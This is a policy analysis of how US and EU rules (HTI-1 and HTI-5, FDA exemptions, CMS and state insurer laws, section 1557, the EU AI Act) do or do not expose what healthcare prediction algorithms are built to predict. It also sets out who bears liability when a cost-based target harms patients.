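None of the 31 attributes explicitly covers the quantity the developer trained the model to predict. The table lists the five attributes most likely to reveal it, with two invented answers for each about the 2019 cost model.

| Source attribute | Answer that hides the target | Answer that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Value produced as an output | A risk score from 0 to 100 | Predicted medical spending over the next year |
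| Intended use | Finding high-risk patients for care management | Finding patients who will be expensive |
| Known risks and limitations | Less accurate for patients with few past claims | Too low for sick people who have trouble getting care |
| Validity in test data | "Strong predictive performance" | Share of the variation in next year's costs that the model explains |
| Fairness in test data | Equally accurate for Black and white patients | At equal scores, Black patients have more chronic conditions |

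ONC's example of an output, the likelihood that a recently discharged patient will be readmitted, specifies the outcome. By that standard, "a risk score from 0 to 100" is too vague, and a developer answering in good faith would have had to mention spending. HTI-1 would therefore probably have exposed the cost target if a certified company had supplied the model.

It would have been less useful against a subtler mismatch. To protect trade secrets, ONC told developers they did not have to detail how they defined their output variables. Epic could have described the output of its first sepsis model as "likelihood of sepsis" without adding that it had counted the cases hospitals billed as sepsis. ONC also let companies choose their own measures of fairness, so the developer of the 2019 model could have reported only the comparison of costs, which made the model look fair.

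One attribute required companies to name whoever funded the technical work on a tool, which should have exposed a sponsor like the drug maker behind Practice Fusion's opioid prompt. But the rule did not require companies to disclose how customers pay for the software or what staff targets customers tie to it.

### Why the government dropped the requirement

On 28 October 2026 the government published ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5. From 28 December, the certification programme no longer requires companies to provide source attributes, let users view and edit them, or analyse and reduce the risks of their predictive tools. ONC had proposed to abolish 34 of its 60 certification criteria but abolished 14, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Removing the source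 attributes was one of the proposals it kept.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. ONC also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI when it proposed the change, according to the law firm Reed Smith. HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion. ONC assumes that developers will spend their savings on new products, so hospitals should not expect lower prices.

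ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the full proposal. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association supported removing duplicate requirements but asked ONC to keep this one. Hospitals and clinicians objected that vetting AI would shift to them, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). Most commenters on the source attributes opposed removing them, and some argued that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy software and check its safety.

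ONC is probably right that clinicians rarely read the attributes, but HTI-1 never required them to, and their habits are weak evidence of whether buyers found the information useful. Buyers already had to chase suppliers for documents, and HTI-5 will make this harder, especially for small hospitals. A large health system can put the 31 attributes into its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, while a rural clinic may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

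The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) argues for keeping the disclosures in machine-readable form and making them part of continuous monitoring. That would meet ONC's objection about busy clinicians. A hospital could search all its tools for those that predict spending, and get a warning whenever a supplier changed an entry. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026. HTI-5 does not stop companies from continuing to provide the information voluntarily.

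### What the FDA covers

ONC's argument that the FDA will oversee safety holds only for software that counts as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software that supports a clinician's decisions if it passes four tests. Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026) lists them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support or advise a health professional, and must let that professional independently review the basis for its advice.

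On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these tests without first asking for public comment. It will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health professional, which makes it easier for companies to sell more specific advice without FDA review. The final test still requires the professional to be able to check the reasoning behind the recommendation. In 2024 ONC expected developers to use the source attributes to help meet that test, so HTI-5 removes a ready-made way to meet it.

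The Cures Act separately exempts administrative software, including software for appointment schedules, decisions about eligibility for benefits, and "analysis of historical claims data to predict future utilization or cost-effectiveness". The last item comes close to describing the 2019 cost model. A supplier that presents its product as a forecast of spending can therefore stay outside FDA review, and a hospital may later use the forecast to decide which patients are sick enough to be assigned a nurse. For most of the software in the documented cases, the FDA does not fill the gap that HTI-5 leaves.

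### Rules for insurers

A Medicare Advantage insurer does not have to reveal what its software predicts. But since January 2024, CMS has required it to base each decision on the patient's own circumstances, including their medical history, their doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. Before the insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, a doctor or other health professional with relevant expertise must review the case. The insurer must also publish any coverage criteria it adds to Medicare's own.

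In February 2024 CMS explained how this applies to algorithms. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need post-acute care, but it cannot end payment based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer need that level of care. For the ten patients in the earlier example, each predicted to need 10 days, the insurer could use day 10 as a reminder to reassess everyone, but it could not send all ten notices just because day 10 had arrived.

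CMS enforces the rule through audits, fines and limits on enrolment, and patients can appeal. The rule does not mention staff targets, so an insurer could still press its case managers to keep stays within 1% of the prediction, as long as each file contained an individual assessment. Five months after the rule took effect, insurers were still reversing nearly all of naviHealth's refusals of nursing-facility admission that were appealed. This suggests that requiring individual review was not enough to prevent many mistaken refusals, though it does not show how often naviHealth broke the rule. CMS proposed further safeguards for AI in Medicare Advantage in November 2024 but left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

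Several states have passed similar laws for the insurers they regulate. The first widely copied one was California's SB 1120.

| Law | In force from | What it requires | Who can learn about the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Software may not rely solely on data about groups; only a qualified professional may refuse care as unnecessary | State regulators, by inspection; insurers' written policies must cover its use |
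| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make a refusal, even in part | Insurance commissioner, by inspection |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | As in California, with a review of the software at least every quarter | Insurance commissioner, by inspection |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | An algorithm may not be the only basis for refusing care | Regulator, doctors, members and the public, who must be told that it is in use |
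| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must personally review each refusal and use independent judgement | No one in particular |

California's ban on relying solely on group data is aimed at estimates like nH Predict's. Inspectors in California, Texas and Maryland could ask what target the software predicts. But none of the five laws requires insurers to tell patients the target, and Nebraska's public notice only has to disclose that an algorithm exists. California's separate rule for Medi-Cal risk scores is unusual because it addresses the target itself.

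Many Americans are not protected by these laws. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, so SB 1120 would not have helped a Californian in Dolores Millam's position. Federal law also shields health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most workers who get insurance through their jobs.

The federal government has also tried to restrict state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and told officials to consider withholding some broadband funding from states that keep them. The order cannot itself override a state law, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Laws like Arizona's are also harder to challenge as AI regulation, because they govern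 who may refuse a claim, whatever software the insurer uses. But a state considering a duty to disclose targets now has to account for the cost of defending it in court.

### Discrimination law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which can be anything from a paper flowchart to a neural network. Since May 2025, hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure any of these traits, and to reduce the risk that using them leads to discrimination.

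This search would have missed the 2019 cost model because its developer had excluded race from the inputs. The general ban still applies to such a model, since it covers a tool's effects as well as its inputs. But someone would have to show that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, and the rule does not require hospitals to make that comparison or publish the model's target. Even fewer requirements apply to no-show software. HHS explained in 2024 that the rule on decision-support tools excludes patient scheduling unrelated to clinical decisions, so a clinic that double-books Beth would be accountable, if at all, only under section 1557's broader ban.

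HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces section 1557. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that harm one group more than another without intent to discriminate. Label choice bias is usually unintentional. Patients can sue under section 1557 themselves, but judges disagree about whether they can do so over unintended effects. The rule that ONC relied on when it removed the source attributes is still in force, but it is therefore weakly enforced against the type of error those attributes might have revealed.

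### What a system is "designed to optimise for"

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a statement of objectives. Under Annex IV, the developer of a high-risk system must record "what the system is designed to optimise for", along with its main design choices, the assumptions behind them and the relevance of its different parameters. For the AI Clinician, this entry would have to describe the reward for survival to day 90.

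The developer must finish this file before selling the system, keep it up to date and retain it for ten years. National authorities can demand it, as can a notified body, an independent organisation that checks certain products before sale. A hospital that buys the system gets instructions for use, which must cover its intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight, but need not repeat the Annex IV entry. Patients have no right to see the file, and authorities must protect the trade secrets in it. A developer that fails in its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

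Medical software is high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body must approve it. That includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act also lists other uses as high-risk, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, deciding on behalf of a public authority who is eligible for healthcare, and setting health insurance prices. Software that a private insurer uses to estimate how long a patient will need a nursing bed is in neither group, unless the insurer is acting for a public authority or the software is also a medical device.

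Whether a model counts as a medical device depends heavily on the purpose its manufacturer states. A company that sells a model to predict which patients will fall ill is probably selling a medical device, but one that sells the same model to forecast budgets probably isn't. European law has a weakness similar to that of the American exemption for administrative software, because a company that describes its cost model accurately may not have to document it. A hospital that gives the model a medical purpose of its own can take on the developer's duties, but may lack the information to fulfil them.

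These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for medical devices, but amendments that the EU adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their developers change the design significantly. The European Commission has also proposed a separate revision of the medical device rules that would exclude devices from the direct application of the Act's high-risk requirements. If the EU adopts it, many developers of medical software may never have to complete the Annex IV file.

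### Who answers for a wrong objective

Suppose Beth's hospital buys a model that predicts patients' costs and uses it to choose patients for its care programme. Beth scores too low to be chosen, so no nurse calls her, and she is admitted to hospital because of her kidney disease. At least four parties contributed to this, and each can blame another.

| Party | What it chose | Its likely defence | How someone could hold it to account |
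|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Spending as the target | The model predicts spending accurately, and the hospital decided how to use it | The hospital, through the contract; a patient, through product liability |
| Insurer | A contract that rewards the hospital for lower spending | It did not choose the software or the patients | Regulators; patients, if it refuses care that their policies cover |
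| Hospital | The use of the score, the threshold and the number of places | The developer sold the model for this purpose, and doctors could add patients | Office for Civil Rights; a patient, through a negligence claim |
| Clinician | Whether to add Beth to the list | Nobody said that the score measured spending | A patient, through a malpractice claim; a licensing board |

Under American malpractice law, courts start with the clinician and compare his or her conduct with what a reasonably careful colleague would have done. This test suits a doctor who ignores an obvious error, but it fits poorly when the problem is the software's target, which the doctor did not choose and could not see. A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence and can also be negligent itself, for example in how it selects and maintains equipment. Courts could extend this second kind of liability to a hospital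 that never asked what its software predicts.

Even then, Beth would have trouble proving that the score harmed her. Suppose the programme lowers a patient's yearly risk of admission from 40% to 32%. Among 1,000 patients wrongly left out, 400 go into hospital instead of 320, so the poor target causes 80 extra admissions. But nobody can tell which 80. For each of the 400 patients, the chance that a nurse would have kept them out of hospital is 80/400, or 20%. American courts generally require a patient to show that negligence more likely than not caused the injury, which means a chance above 50%. All 400 could lose, although the hospital's mistake harmed 80 of them. Some states compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome, but usually in cases of missed diagnosis. A regulator that can act on harm to a whole group is better placed to deal with this kind of error than a court that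 hears one patient at a time.

Under product liability law, a patient can claim against a manufacturer for harm from a defective product without proving carelessness, but American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. A developer can also argue that a clinician made the final decision. In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A patient who sues could obtain an Annex IV file this way. But the directive compensates people for injury, not for being passed over, so a patient in Beth's position would still have to link the low score to her time in hospital.

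An insurer is easier to connect with the harm when it refuses to pay for a particular stay, but the consequences can be small. Under the US Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Aetna Health v. Davila*, members of employer-funded plans can generally recover only the benefit the plan owed them and sometimes their legal costs. If such a plan wrongly refuses 100 people care worth $10,000 each, and 20 of them challenge it and win, it pays out $200,000 and keeps $800,000. Medicare Advantage members have their own appeals system, and the *Lokken* plaintiffs have got this far only by relying on what UnitedHealthcare's documents promised about who would decide.

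Sometimes the government sets the objective. In WISeR, CMS wrote the payment formula, which rewards companies for refusals that stand. A patient can appeal against a refusal, but the formula itself is a matter for Congress and the voters.

### Why a human reviewer does not settle it

Most of these rules require a qualified person to review the case before an insurer refuses care, which can protect patients. In Texas, WISeR's software approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, according to records described by Nonalgorithmic. The clinicians approved 58% of the requests that the software had not (22 of every 38). Without their review, many more patients would have waited for care or gone without it.

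Laws on human review cover explicit refusals, which are already the most visible part of the problem. When an insurer's software proposes to end payment for a patient in a nursing facility, there is a named, dated case file for a reviewer to check. A care programme that selects patients by score issues no refusal to those below the threshold, such as Beth, so nobody sends her file to a doctor and she gets no letter to appeal against. Patients whom an appointment system double-books without telling them also have no refusal to appeal against or have reviewed.

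The reviewing doctor also works within an objective that other people have set, through choices such as EviCore's threshold for automatic approval or naviHealth's 1% target. If the refusal is wrong, the record shows the doctor's signature but may not name the people who chose the target, the threshold and the staff goals.

Laws could require those names too. Obermeyer and colleagues recommend that a senior manager take responsibility for an organisation's list of algorithms. A regulator could ask that manager to sign a statement of each algorithm's target, threshold and related staff goals. An insurer could still defend its choices, but it could no longer answer questions about the objective by pointing to the doctor who signed the letter. None of the American rules described here requires such a signature.
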